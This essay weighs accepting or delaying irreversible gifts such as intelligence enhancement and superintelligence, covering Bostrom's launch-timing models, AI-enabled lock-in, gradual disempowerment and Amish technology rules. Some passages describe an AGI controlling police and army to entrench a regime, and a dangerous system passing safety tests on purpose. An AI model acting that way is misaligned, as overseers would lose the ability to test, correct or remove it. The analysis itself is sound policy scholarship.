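Suppose an irreversible gift has a 70% chance of doing good worth 100 and a 30% chance of doing harm worth 200. Accepting it now is worth 10 on average (70 minus 60), so people who had to decide immediately should accept it. But suppose they could wait until they knew whether the gift was good, and would lose 15 from the delay. They would then accept it only if it was good, so waiting would be worth 55 on average (70 minus 15).

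| Choice | If the gift is good (70%) | If it is harmful (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept now, with no way back | 100 | −200 | 10 |
| Wait for the truth, then decide | 85 | −15 | 55 |
| Accept now, and undo it for 20 if it proves bad | 100 | −20 | 64 |

Waiting avoids a 30% chance of losing 200, an average loss of 60. Accepting now is therefore better only if people would lose more than 60 by waiting. The size of the benefit doesn't affect this comparison, because people get it either way. Someone who argues for haste because a gift is wonderful must still show how much of it people would lose by waiting.

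The answer changes if people can undo a bad gift with little loss. If undoing it would lose them 20, accepting now is worth 64, which is better than waiting. If waiting would lose them 15, they should accept at once whenever undoing a bad gift would lose them less than 50.

These figures apply only if people are certain to learn the truth while they wait. If they don't learn it, they face the same gamble as before and have lost 15 by waiting. Waiting is worth exactly as much as accepting now if the chance of learning the truth is one in four, and less if the chance is lower.

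### Changes to the mind

A brain change that raises intelligence is a hard case because it is difficult both to undo and to learn from. The people who know most about it are those whose minds it has altered, so the change may have affected how they judge it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her main everyday example is having a first child. She also imagines that people can become vampires. Everyone who has done so recommends it, but they all say that no human could understand what it is like. People deciding whether to become vampires can't imagine that life well enough to judge it, and they don't know which values they would judge it by afterwards. Paul concludes that people cannot make such a choice rationally by imagining how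 each life would feel, but they can still decide whether they want to find out.

One reply is that people can rely on the experience of others. A couple who cannot imagine being parents can still read surveys of parents who resemble them. This is a good reply about children, since billions of people have had them. But the first volunteers for a brain change would have no earlier reports to read, and later volunteers would have reports only from people with altered minds.

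Those reports are weaker evidence if people would often approve of a change that was bad for them. Suppose researchers think there is a 70% chance that the change is good, and that 95% of people would be glad of a good one. If only 20% would be glad of a bad one, hearing that a volunteer is glad should raise the researchers' estimate to about 92%. But if the change tends to make people content, so that 90% would be glad even of a bad one, the same report should raise it only to 71%. Researchers would then learn more from a volunteer who regretted the change, which should lower their estimate to 54%.

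The philosopher William MacAskill describes a more extreme version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A future dictator might rule over people he had designed to approve of him. He would not need to spy on them, and their approval would not be evidence that he ruled well. People might also do this to themselves. A religious zealot could choose to change his mind so that no evidence could ever turn him against his faith and he would want to stay that way.

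Some later approval should still count. Adults who learn to read also judge the result with a changed mind, and people don't usually dismiss their gratitude. But they can explain what they have gained in terms that people who can't read will understand, and they can still complain about the change. Researchers could look for the same signs after a brain change. They could also ask volunteers to write down beforehand what would count as a bad result, then ask the volunteers' old friends whether it had happened.

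The best evidence would come from a temporary change. A woman who was more intelligent for a month and then returned to her old mind would remember both conditions. Mill thought that people who have known two pleasures are the best judges of which is better, and she would come closer to meeting that standard than anyone who had known only one of the conditions. She would still be an imperfect judge, because she might no longer understand what she had found valuable while she was more intelligent.

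### The case against delay

If the world held back a sound cure for every cancer until a first group had lived with it for five years, about 50 million people would die in the meantime, and nobody could undo the delay for them. A patient with three months to live would die long before a three-year wait ended, and she has little to fear from a side effect that appears after ten years. Healthy people who want the same drug as a precaution have time to wait and more to fear from late side effects. A single waiting period for everyone would therefore be much too long for the dying patient or too short for healthy people.

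Some caution may also be just a preference for what people already have. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks raising human intelligence would be bad, they should ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they must believe human intelligence is already at or near the best possible level, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, they are probably showing status quo bias.

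In a second version of the test, a poison in the water supply will damage everyone's brain, so doctors offset the damage with a therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave people more intelligent than they had ever been. Few would want to damage their brains to return to the original level, although people who object to enhancement seem committed to thinking that level was better.

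Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to prefer the present state. For example, it may have evolved for a reason, or the change itself may be burdensome or risky. Their test therefore works best against people who want to refuse an enhancement permanently. Someone who wants to postpone it may agree that people would be better off cleverer, but think that an irreversible mistake would do more harm than a delay. However, she could give the same reason every year, and so never accept the enhancement without ever having to defend a permanent refusal.

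People may also learn nothing by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the planner decides. Many gifts yield information only if somebody uses them. If nobody takes an unexplained cure, doctors may know no more about its long-term effects in 2036 than they do now. In the worked example, a delay in which people learn nothing lowers the value of accepting by 15, from 10 to −5, so they would have done better to refuse at the start.

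The same doubt arises about pausing AI development. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If so, a pause would be more useful later, when people could study the system that worries them.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to building the AI system itself. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations to later work.

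Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If they survive the launch, they would face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so when x is below about 97%. If people gained only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) put the 1,400 years in its headline, but noted that the figure is hypothetical and has no clinical evidence behind it.

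In a second model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk of disaster. About 2.5% of the population dies during each year of waiting, so people should wait only as long as the risk is falling fast enough to make up for these deaths. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year who would otherwise have lived to see a successful launch, so waiting no longer helps. The table gives the best waiting time for other cases.

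| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The other assumptions that Bostrom tries hardly change the best launch time when safety research is fast, but they can change it completely when research is slow. For example, if the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the simple timing model favours launching at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait is 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again, and if people also care less about adding years to an already long life, the best wait is 4.4 years. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is right, so the model gives little guidance when safety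 research is slow.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes available, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for a few months or years before general use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would decide when to launch based on test results rather than a date set in advance. In his model, the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk, so testing can expose a very unsafe system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The model leaves out the possibility that a dangerous system recognises the tests and passes them on purpose.

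He also lists ways a pause could do harm. Developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Faster chips might accumulate, making progress explosive when the pause ended. Governments might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce the pause, or never lift it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that a pause prevents the new dangers that each further step would bring, but leaves people exposed to existing systems.

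### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation ignores people who have not been born and most of what living people want. He thinks the average person would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030. A planner who overrode that choice for people's own good would be a paternalist. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

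A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If someone in 1800 had offered people with 40 years left a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction, accepting would have raised their life expectancy from 40 years to 70, but everyone born since then would probably never have existed.

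Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his figure for risk could also stand for the fraction of people who die. Under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 90% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, which suggests that life expectancy alone is a poor guide to such decisions, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

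In reply to comments on the paper, Bostrom wrote that he was examining one part of a complicated question and would not endorse this perspective as the whole truth. The paper also disclaims any particular policy. One commenter predicted that people would quote it anyway as a general argument for going faster. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a heading that ends "so we should go for it", though he also mentioned the case for slowing down near the end.

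Much of the disagreement is about whose lives count. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes the usual argument for delay, which is that the vast number of future people outweighs the deaths of those who miss a cure. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept higher risks. Bostrom's model leaves out future people, which would explain why his figures for acceptable risk are much higher.

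Bostrom also makes a good argument for patience. If medicine were to cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for a safe superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they would face in a ten-year wait today. He calls this a bargain. Accepting a well-tested cure from a weaker system could therefore make it much easier to postpone a dangerous gift from a stronger one.

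### How lock-in could last

Bostrom's models have only two outcomes, disaster or a long and healthy life. But people could survive and still be stuck for a very long time with a government or a set of values that they would have rejected if they had waited. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines this possibility. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. On this definition, a feature can be locked in before it exists. For example, a country that still holds elections might already be certain to end up as a dictatorship.

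MacAskill explains how a dominant power could use AI to preserve a constitution indefinitely. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. It would put the AGI in control of the police and the army, and store copies in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. From time to time it would reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. A free automated administration would supply some of the systems needed for this, though it would not take any of these steps by itself.

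Longer life could have a similar effect. Bostrom treats 1,400 years of it as a benefit, and for most people it would be. But MacAskill points out that death has always limited how long any ruler's values could last, and asks readers to imagine Stalin living indefinitely and filling the Politburo with copies of himself. A patient who takes an anti-ageing drug harms nobody, but if rulers take it too, everyone loses one of the oldest protections against tyranny. People could respond with strict term limits instead of refusing the drug.

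Hardly any regime or creed has lasted unchanged for even a thousand years, which is some reason to doubt that one could become permanent. MacAskill answers that past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values and were often surprised by new inventions or foreign enemies. Advanced AI could remove each of these obstacles. He also argues that a group could start with modest power and build on it, using ten secure years to make itself secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40.

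Suppose such a group has a 90% chance of surviving each period. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, the group has a 59% chance of lasting 310 years and a 12% chance of lasting more than ten million. If every period lasts ten years, it has a 12% chance of lasting even 200 years. The argument therefore depends on whether power lets people secure their position for longer and longer, and no one has seen this happen over more than a few centuries.

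Supporters of the idea have admitted its weaknesses. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* concedes that the blog's case for societies that stay stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy". That case relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later developed the argument with Finnveden and Shulman. MacAskill is also uncertain, and expects the variance in how good the long-term future might be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

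Even a small chance of lasting lock-in can outweigh a large loss from delay. In the worked example, a 30% chance of losing 200 justified any delay that lost less than 60. A 1% chance of losing 20,000 would justify any delay that lost less than 200. But this reasoning can also justify waiting forever, because someone can always suggest a tiny chance of an even larger loss. Refusal can also cause lock-in, if a temporary ban becomes permanent or a government keeps the powers it took to enforce one. People who use lock-in as a reason to wait should therefore compare how likely it is if they accept and if they refuse. Many small gifts could also cause lock-in together, even if no single one would.

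### Trials, small groups, expiry dates and ways back

People can usually try a gift on a small scale before deciding whether to accept it everywhere, and a trial is often the only way to learn anything. Suppose 1% of a population accepts the irreversible gift from the worked example now, while everyone else waits to see the result. The average value for the whole population is 54.55, almost as high as if people had learned the truth without a trial. If nobody tried the gift, they would learn nothing and the value would be −5.

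But the volunteers gain only 10 on average, while the people who wait gain 55. It would be fairest to start with those who lose most from waiting, such as patients who have no other treatment. Because very ill people may die before slow side effects appear, researchers would then need a second group of healthy volunteers.

A small group can also go first to protect everyone else. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a plan that gives selected defenders early access to a powerful AI model before the public can download it. The defenders gain time to prepare, but the analysis also includes the losses from the delay and the harm that builds up before the public release. The same plan would be dangerous for an enhancement that gave its first users an advantage, because they might use it to keep others from catching up. It would also be useless for a gift that spreads by itself, such as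 the mosquito.

A country could accept an automated administration with an expiry date, so that it would end after five years unless parliament voted to renew it. Some measures with such dates do end. The United States banned certain assault weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Others become permanent. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. If a country dismissed its officials after accepting the AI system, parliament would have no practical choice but to renew it.

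A decision to wait also needs a deadline. Bostrom compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water, and could think "not today" every time. A government that holds back a cure should therefore say when it will decide and what it hopes to learn by then. If it has learned nothing by that date, it should either begin a trial or admit that it is refusing the cure.

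It can also be worth paying to keep the ability to undo a gift. In the worked example, people who can wait should pay up to 9 in advance for the option to undo the gift later at a price of 20, because this option raises the value of their best choice from 55 to 64. If the giver will not let them wait, they should pay up to 54. The option must also remain usable, and people can check this only by using it now and then. For example, a ministry that has never tried to restore its old records cannot be sure that it would succeed.

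Being able to reverse a change to the mind is not enough protection, because the changed person may no longer want to reverse it. It would be safer if the change wore off after a month and the person could renew it only after spending some time with her old mind. If a company could offer only a permanent version, she would have to trust the gratitude of earlier users, who could no longer tell her what they had lost.

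## Many acceptable gifts adding up to a loss of control

A country could test every gift carefully, keep a way to give each one up, and still end up with little say over its own future. This could happen through hundreds of sensible decisions to accept gifts, even if no single gift justified a refusal. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

### How influence could drain away

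The argument begins with why institutions treat people tolerably well. Part of the reason is voting and consumer choice, and part is that economies, cultures and states have never been able to run without people. A king who starved his peasants lost his harvest and then his army, so even peasants without rights had some protection.

AI that did the same work better and more cheaply would remove this need.

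| Area | What people supply now | How this protects them | What could change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Companies have to pay workers and make things people want | AI does the work, and companies sell more to each other |
| Culture | Writers, performers and audiences | Ideas that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out | AI produces most of what people read and watch, and harmful ideas no longer need healthy followers to spread |
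| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and votes | Governments that mistreat people lose revenue and face strikes | AI companies pay the taxes, and machines do the work of officials and police |

*Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people might lose control without any AI system disobeying them. In its scenario, a financial firm lets AI do its trading and makes more money, so its competitors copy it. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they don't understand their AI systems well enough to change how the systems behave. All these systems pursue measures of success, such as profit, that only roughly match what is good for people.

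Each loss makes the others more likely. A company that no longer needs workers can lobby for laws that workers would once have stopped with a strike. Films and articles written by AI can make keeping decisions in human hands seem old-fashioned. A government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to listen to everyone else. Critics of foreign aid say the same of governments that live on donors' money. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes another loop, in which institutions delegate more to AI because people look slow beside it, and people then get less practice and look slower still.

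Sharma and colleagues expect that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the AI makes most of the judgements in those teams, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even though a person still signs it.

### Why each gift can pass its own review

Suppose a state has 100 kinds of administrative work. If the government breaks the constitution, officials can stop it by refusing to work, but only while at least 30 kinds of work still depend on them. Automating the first 70 kinds does not weaken this power, and an honest reviewer would approve each one. The officials lose the power when the 71st is automated, but that gift looks just like the others, and probably nobody knows that the limit is 30.

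The loss can also be steady. If each gift reduces citizens' remaining influence by 1%, they may reasonably accept that for a faster tax office. After 100 such gifts, they have 37% of the influence they started with. The reviewers never see this cumulative loss because they compare each gift with the situation the day before, which already includes the effects of all the earlier gifts.

A government could instead limit how much of its administration may run without people, and count every new gift toward that limit. The limit would be partly a guess, but reviewers would at least have to consider the total.

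### Objections to the argument

The economist Tyler Cowen calls this one of the smarter arguments he has seen, but he is far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI systems, which would provide checks and balances, and he doubts that systems in China and America would collude against humans. He points out that any one person would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but that societies hardly ever do this.

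People can lose influence even if they never had control and nobody colludes. Drivers who each take the car to save ten minutes cause a traffic jam without planning one. A lone person is also safe partly because other people have votes and jobs, and they object when someone mistreats him because they could be next. If they lose that leverage, he loses their protection. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, because if most people owned AI systems that really served them, they would lose influence much more slowly, or not at all.

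Davidson argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that if AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but the income would still go to people, because people own the capital. These owners could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax the AI systems' earnings. He therefore expects power to end up with a few people rather than with none. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as such extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He reasons that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach a deal.

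This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little reassurance to someone who lives on wages and owns no shares. Ownership can also become a formality. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in what it collects. British monarchs did notice that they were losing power, and some fought to keep it, but Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This supports Davidson's view that rulers would see the loss coming, though it also shows that they may not be able to prevent it.

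Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since a well-aligned system might be less selfish and more competent than people. Handing over some decisions surely wouldn't be bad, but people would have to be able to tell whether the system was still aligned and take the decisions back if it wasn't.

Another objection is that institutions do not serve most people very well now. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with public opinion on 1,779 questions and found that ordinary citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. 80,000 Hours accepts that societies wage wars and pollute, but notes that people have on the whole become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The argument requires only that being useful gives people some protection. Where it gives them very little, they have less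 to lose, and an automated administration might treat them better than corrupt officials do, but they would be less able to resist if it later treated them worse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and his co-authors include only the feedback that makes things worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technology and changed its course. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden upheaval, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

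Jedlička is right that the argument leaves out too much politics. But much resistance depends on the leverage that AI would remove. A dockers' strike can close a port only if the port needs dockers. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, when few people have lost anything. Davidson would rather leave most work on this problem until later, when people understand it better and have stronger AI to help them. Waiting is reasonable if people will still have the leverage to act on what they learn.

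### What would show that it is happening

People who hand decisions to AI have delegated power rather than lost it if they can still overrule the system, replace it and change the rules. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) speak of permanent disempowerment only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it.

Governments can test all three. They could have officials overrule the AI in a random sample of cases, then record whether the decision held and what expense or harm followed. A ministry could also run one district without the AI each year. If doing so takes more time and outside help each time, the ministry is losing its ability to replace the system. Researchers could repeat Gilens and Page's study every few years to see whether voters still affect policy. Economists could track how much of people's income comes from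 work, from things they own, and from payments that a government could stop.

The most direct test would compare regions that automated early with those that automated late. If the argument is right, governments and companies would start to treat people worse where they no longer need human work. If courts, benefits and elections held up just as well in the early regions for ten or twenty years, the argument's central premise would look doubtful.

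Layoffs alone are weak evidence of a loss of control. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. But those workers may find other jobs, and a chief executive may attribute layoffs to AI rather than admit that he hired too many people.

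Armed forces are harder to study. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders might lose control in steps too small for anyone to detect until their authority was gone. It suggests looking for trends over time, but says researchers still need to define clearly what they would measure.

### Why one party's refusal may fail

People who foresaw the process might still be unable to stop it. Suppose a giver offers the same gift to ten parties. Each party that accepts gains 3, but each acceptance also takes 1 from all ten parties. A party is therefore 2 better off accepting than refusing, whatever the others do.

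| Other parties that accept | Result for a party that accepts | Result for a party that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 6 | −4 | −6 |
| 9 | −7 | −9 |

If all ten accept, each ends at −7, although each would have ended at 0 if all had refused. If only one party refuses, it ends at −9. Its refusal leaves each of the others at −6 instead of −7, but it doesn't stop any of them from accepting.

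The conflict exists only when each party gains between 1 and 10 from accepting. Each then does better by accepting, but they are all worse off if everyone accepts. If each gained less than 1, nobody would accept. If each gained more than 10, they would all be better off accepting than refusing together.

Refusal can be worthwhile even if not all the parties agree to it. If four refuse together and six accept, the four end at −6, which is slightly better than the −7 they would get if all ten accepted. But the six end at −3, and any one of the four could improve its own result to −4 by accepting while the other three kept refusing.

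Repeated dealings can help parties keep an agreement to refuse gifts. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) describes the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which pairs of programs played a similar game many times. A program that cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move did best. This strategy is harder to use among ten parties, because a party that retaliates by accepting the next gift also hurts those that kept their word.

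Hila finds the same problem in how people use AI at work. An analyst who checks every AI-written report falls behind colleagues who don't, so she stops checking too, and eventually nobody can rely on any of the reports. Hila thinks people can avoid this if they talk to each other and their institutions set standards. For example, an employer could require a named person to check each report.

A single refusal matters more when people accept mainly because others have. Suppose ten parties are offered a gift. The first will accept in any case, the second once one party has accepted, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten accept. If the second party refuses altogether, only the first accepts, because each of the others needs at least two acceptances before it.

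### Companies that automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas analyze a similar conflict among companies. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and an AI that can do his job costs $30, so a company saves $70 a day by replacing him. He spends half his income on the industry's products, and after losing his job he recovers only 30% of that income. The industry then loses $35 a day in sales. If ten companies share that loss equally, the one that dismissed him bears only $3.50 of it.

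Before the cost of installing the AI, replacing him is worth $66.50 a day to that company but only $35 to the ten companies together. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, the companies will automate up to 1.9 times as many tasks as would be best for their own profits, even if they all foresee the result. More competitors make the problem worse because each bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopoly would bear the whole loss, so it would automate only as many tasks as was best for its profits.

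In this model, voluntary agreements fail because each company gains by breaking them. A basic income helps the people who lose their jobs but leaves the companies' incentive unchanged. The only solution is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that automating it causes the other companies, here $31.50 a day. The companies in the model decide only once, but real companies meet the same competitors every year, so an agreement might last longer than the model implies.

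### Cleverer people and rival states

A brain change that raises intelligence could create the same conflict. If ten people apply for one job and one of them accepts the change, her chances improve and everyone else's fall. If all ten accept it, each has the same chance as before but also has to live with any side effects.

But intelligence is useful for more than beating other people. One of the ten might find a better treatment for malaria. If each acceptance gave every party 1 instead of taking 1 away, all ten would end at 13, and anyone who refused would be depriving the others. Before a community restricts an enhancement, it therefore has to ask how much of the benefit comes from getting ahead of other people. Most of the benefit of a drug that made people taller would come from this, but hardly any of the benefit of one that prevented dementia would.

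A state that refuses a capability alone can suffer great harm. Suppose ten states can each have an AI system that commands their forces faster than any officer. A state that keeps its officers in charge while the others accept may lose a war, and its refusal would end once the enemy took control. If all ten accept, none gains an advantage over the others, and a mistake by any of the systems could start a war before a human understood what was happening.

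Davidson thinks the leading states could reach an agreement, because there are few of them and they will deal with each other for a long time. They would still need to check that everyone kept to it. A satellite can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer thinks about an order before approving it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

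### When a community may forbid acceptance

A community is not being paternalistic when it forbids a gift in order to protect people other than the recipient. Mill's principle allows a community to prevent harm to others, but he did not count every loss as such a harm. He wrote that someone who wins a competitive examination benefits from other people's disappointment, and that society owes the losers no protection. On his view, a community could not forbid the brain change merely because people who took it would get the best jobs.

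A community would have a better case for a ban if even those who accepted ended up worse off than if nobody had, as in the ten-party example. It should also have tried milder rules first and have reason to think that a ban will work. A town that forbids what every neighbouring town accepts may hurt its own members without sparing them any of the damage.

The ban may also apply to someone who needs the gift. A member who would gain 3 from it gives up a net benefit of 2 by obeying, which spares the other nine members a total loss of 9. They could give her 2 and still be 7 better off. They owe her some such compensation because she is giving up a benefit for their sake.

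Now suppose the change would treat one member's brain injury, so she would gain 12 from it. The ban leaves her 11 worse off. The others could not make up for that even if they gave her everything they saved, so they should let her accept. Sports authorities similarly permit athletes to take a banned drug for a genuine illness.

A charge of 9 for each acceptance would separate the two cases without anyone having to judge them. The member who gains 3 would refuse, and the one who gains 12 would pay and accept. A charge works well for companies but badly for patients, because a poor woman with a brain injury may need the gift more than anyone and be unable to pay. The community should grant free exemptions for medical needs. It should also review the ban regularly, since the people it harms are usually a minority and would find it hard to end.

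### How Amish communities decide

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have been making such decisions for more than a century. Many use propane refrigerators, and some run workshops full of modern machines, though outsiders often think they reject all modern technology. In 2015 they numbered more than 300,000 in nearly 2,200 church districts, according to Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand*. The strictest Amish will not speak into a telephone, but mobile phones have been fairly common around one Indiana town for years.

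Each Amish district has only about 16 to 20 households and decides for itself. Twice a year, before communion, its members review their rules, the *Ordnung*, which they hardly ever write down. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide for them, but he runs the meetings and can delay a change or ignore it while it spreads. Anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it.

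Members care less about what a device does than about what it will do to their families and neighbours. They believe free use of cars would scatter families, though they don't think cars are wrong in themselves. They worry most about technology that makes individuals independent of each other. A bishop told Nolt that his church preferred horses because "when the horse gets tired, you have to stop."

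The Amish refuse mains electricity for a reason very close to the argument about many small gifts. A house with a socket in every room is ready for any device, so the family has in effect accepted the next one before anyone has discussed it. The Amish choose the device first and then find a separate source of power for it, such as a battery for a clock, so each new device needs its own decision.

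The Amish also hold trials of new technology. Newport's *approach technology like the amish* cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who describes how an enthusiast asks the bishops for permission to try something new, and the whole community then watches how it affects him. Other trials are less orderly, with people testing a rule for months or years until the church either gets used to the new practice or tells them to stop. Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in their homes in the early 1900s, then disconnected them in 1910 after gossip on the lines had caused quarrels. Neighbours later put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes.

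The exceptions follow the same reasoning. An Amish man may not own a car, but he can hire a driver, because he then still depends on someone else. The rules are strictest in schools, slightly looser in homes and loosest on distant building sites. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a settlement where about 100 building crews left every day and needed to make calls. Ministers feared that mobile phones would bring in pornography and secret affairs, so the settlement developed a "black-box phone", a bulky device that each crew shares. It runs off a car's cigarette lighter and cannot send texts or reach the internet.

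People promise to obey the *Ordnung* when they are baptised, knowing that the church may excommunicate them if they break it, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*. During shunning, other members may refuse to speak to them. But churches often tolerate violations. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones against their church's rule, and one minister had a Facebook account.

Disagreements can also split a church. In 1927 half of a congregation of Old Order Mennonites, a closely related group, refused communion wine from a bishop who had accepted the car. The Wenger Mennonites, who formed in this split, grew to about 16,000 people, according to Penn State University Press, which published a book about them.

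Between 80% and 90% of young Amish people choose to stay, according to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*. Many are probably content, but the choice is less free than that figure suggests. Amish children get little formal schooling, which makes it harder to earn a living elsewhere, and anyone who leaves may lose touch with their family.

### What Amish refusal depends on

The Amish show that a community can selectively refuse popular technologies for generations. But they have advantages that a large country lacks, because their districts are small, neighbours can see who owns a car, and members expect to live beside each other for life. Even the Amish find phones harder to control than cars, because people can hide them. Rules about AI would probably be hard to enforce for the same reason, since people can use it without anyone noticing.

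The harm the Amish fear is also mostly local. Televisions in the next town do not interrupt a family's dinner, so a district that refuses them gets nearly all the benefit of refusing, whereas each of the ten parties suffers from every acceptance elsewhere. Business is the exception. After the recession of 2009, more Amish owners said they could not compete without phones. The Amish owner of a Philadelphia market stall that had a website told a newspaper, "You have to do what you have to do to stay in business" (summarised in Peaceful Societies, 2017).

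The Amish can also turn to the outside world when they need it. After a gunman attacked an Amish school at Nickel Mines in October 2006, families in Lancaster County used their phones heavily to share news and comfort each other (Peaceful Societies, 2007). If all of humanity refused a gift, it would have no neighbours to borrow it from in an emergency.

Above all, the Amish need a state that tolerates them. Hostetler (1971) writes in *Children in Amish Society* that some parents went to prison rather than send their children to schools that would prepare them for another way of life. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish children attend school after the eighth grade. But ABA Journal's *Amish family ordered by state appellate court to use electric sewer pump* describes a Pennsylvania case in which a divided court enforced a local sewer rule over a family's religious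 objections. The Amish also refuse to fight, so they rely on other Americans to defend the country.

A state that refused military AI would have no such protector unless its allies agreed to defend it. Gradual disempowerment could also weaken the protection the Amish have now, because courts and voters would matter less. A district could still turn down an AI tutor or a milking robot. But if AI-run companies started buying up farmland, an Amish couple might be unable to afford a farm, even if their church had refused everything else.

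## How mathematicians answered an offer of hundreds of AI results in 2026

Mathematicians heard about the results in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's model had already produced them. Unlike an Amish district, which can argue about a device before anybody brings it home, they could only argue about how the company should publish the results and whether it should produce any more.

### From the letter to the release

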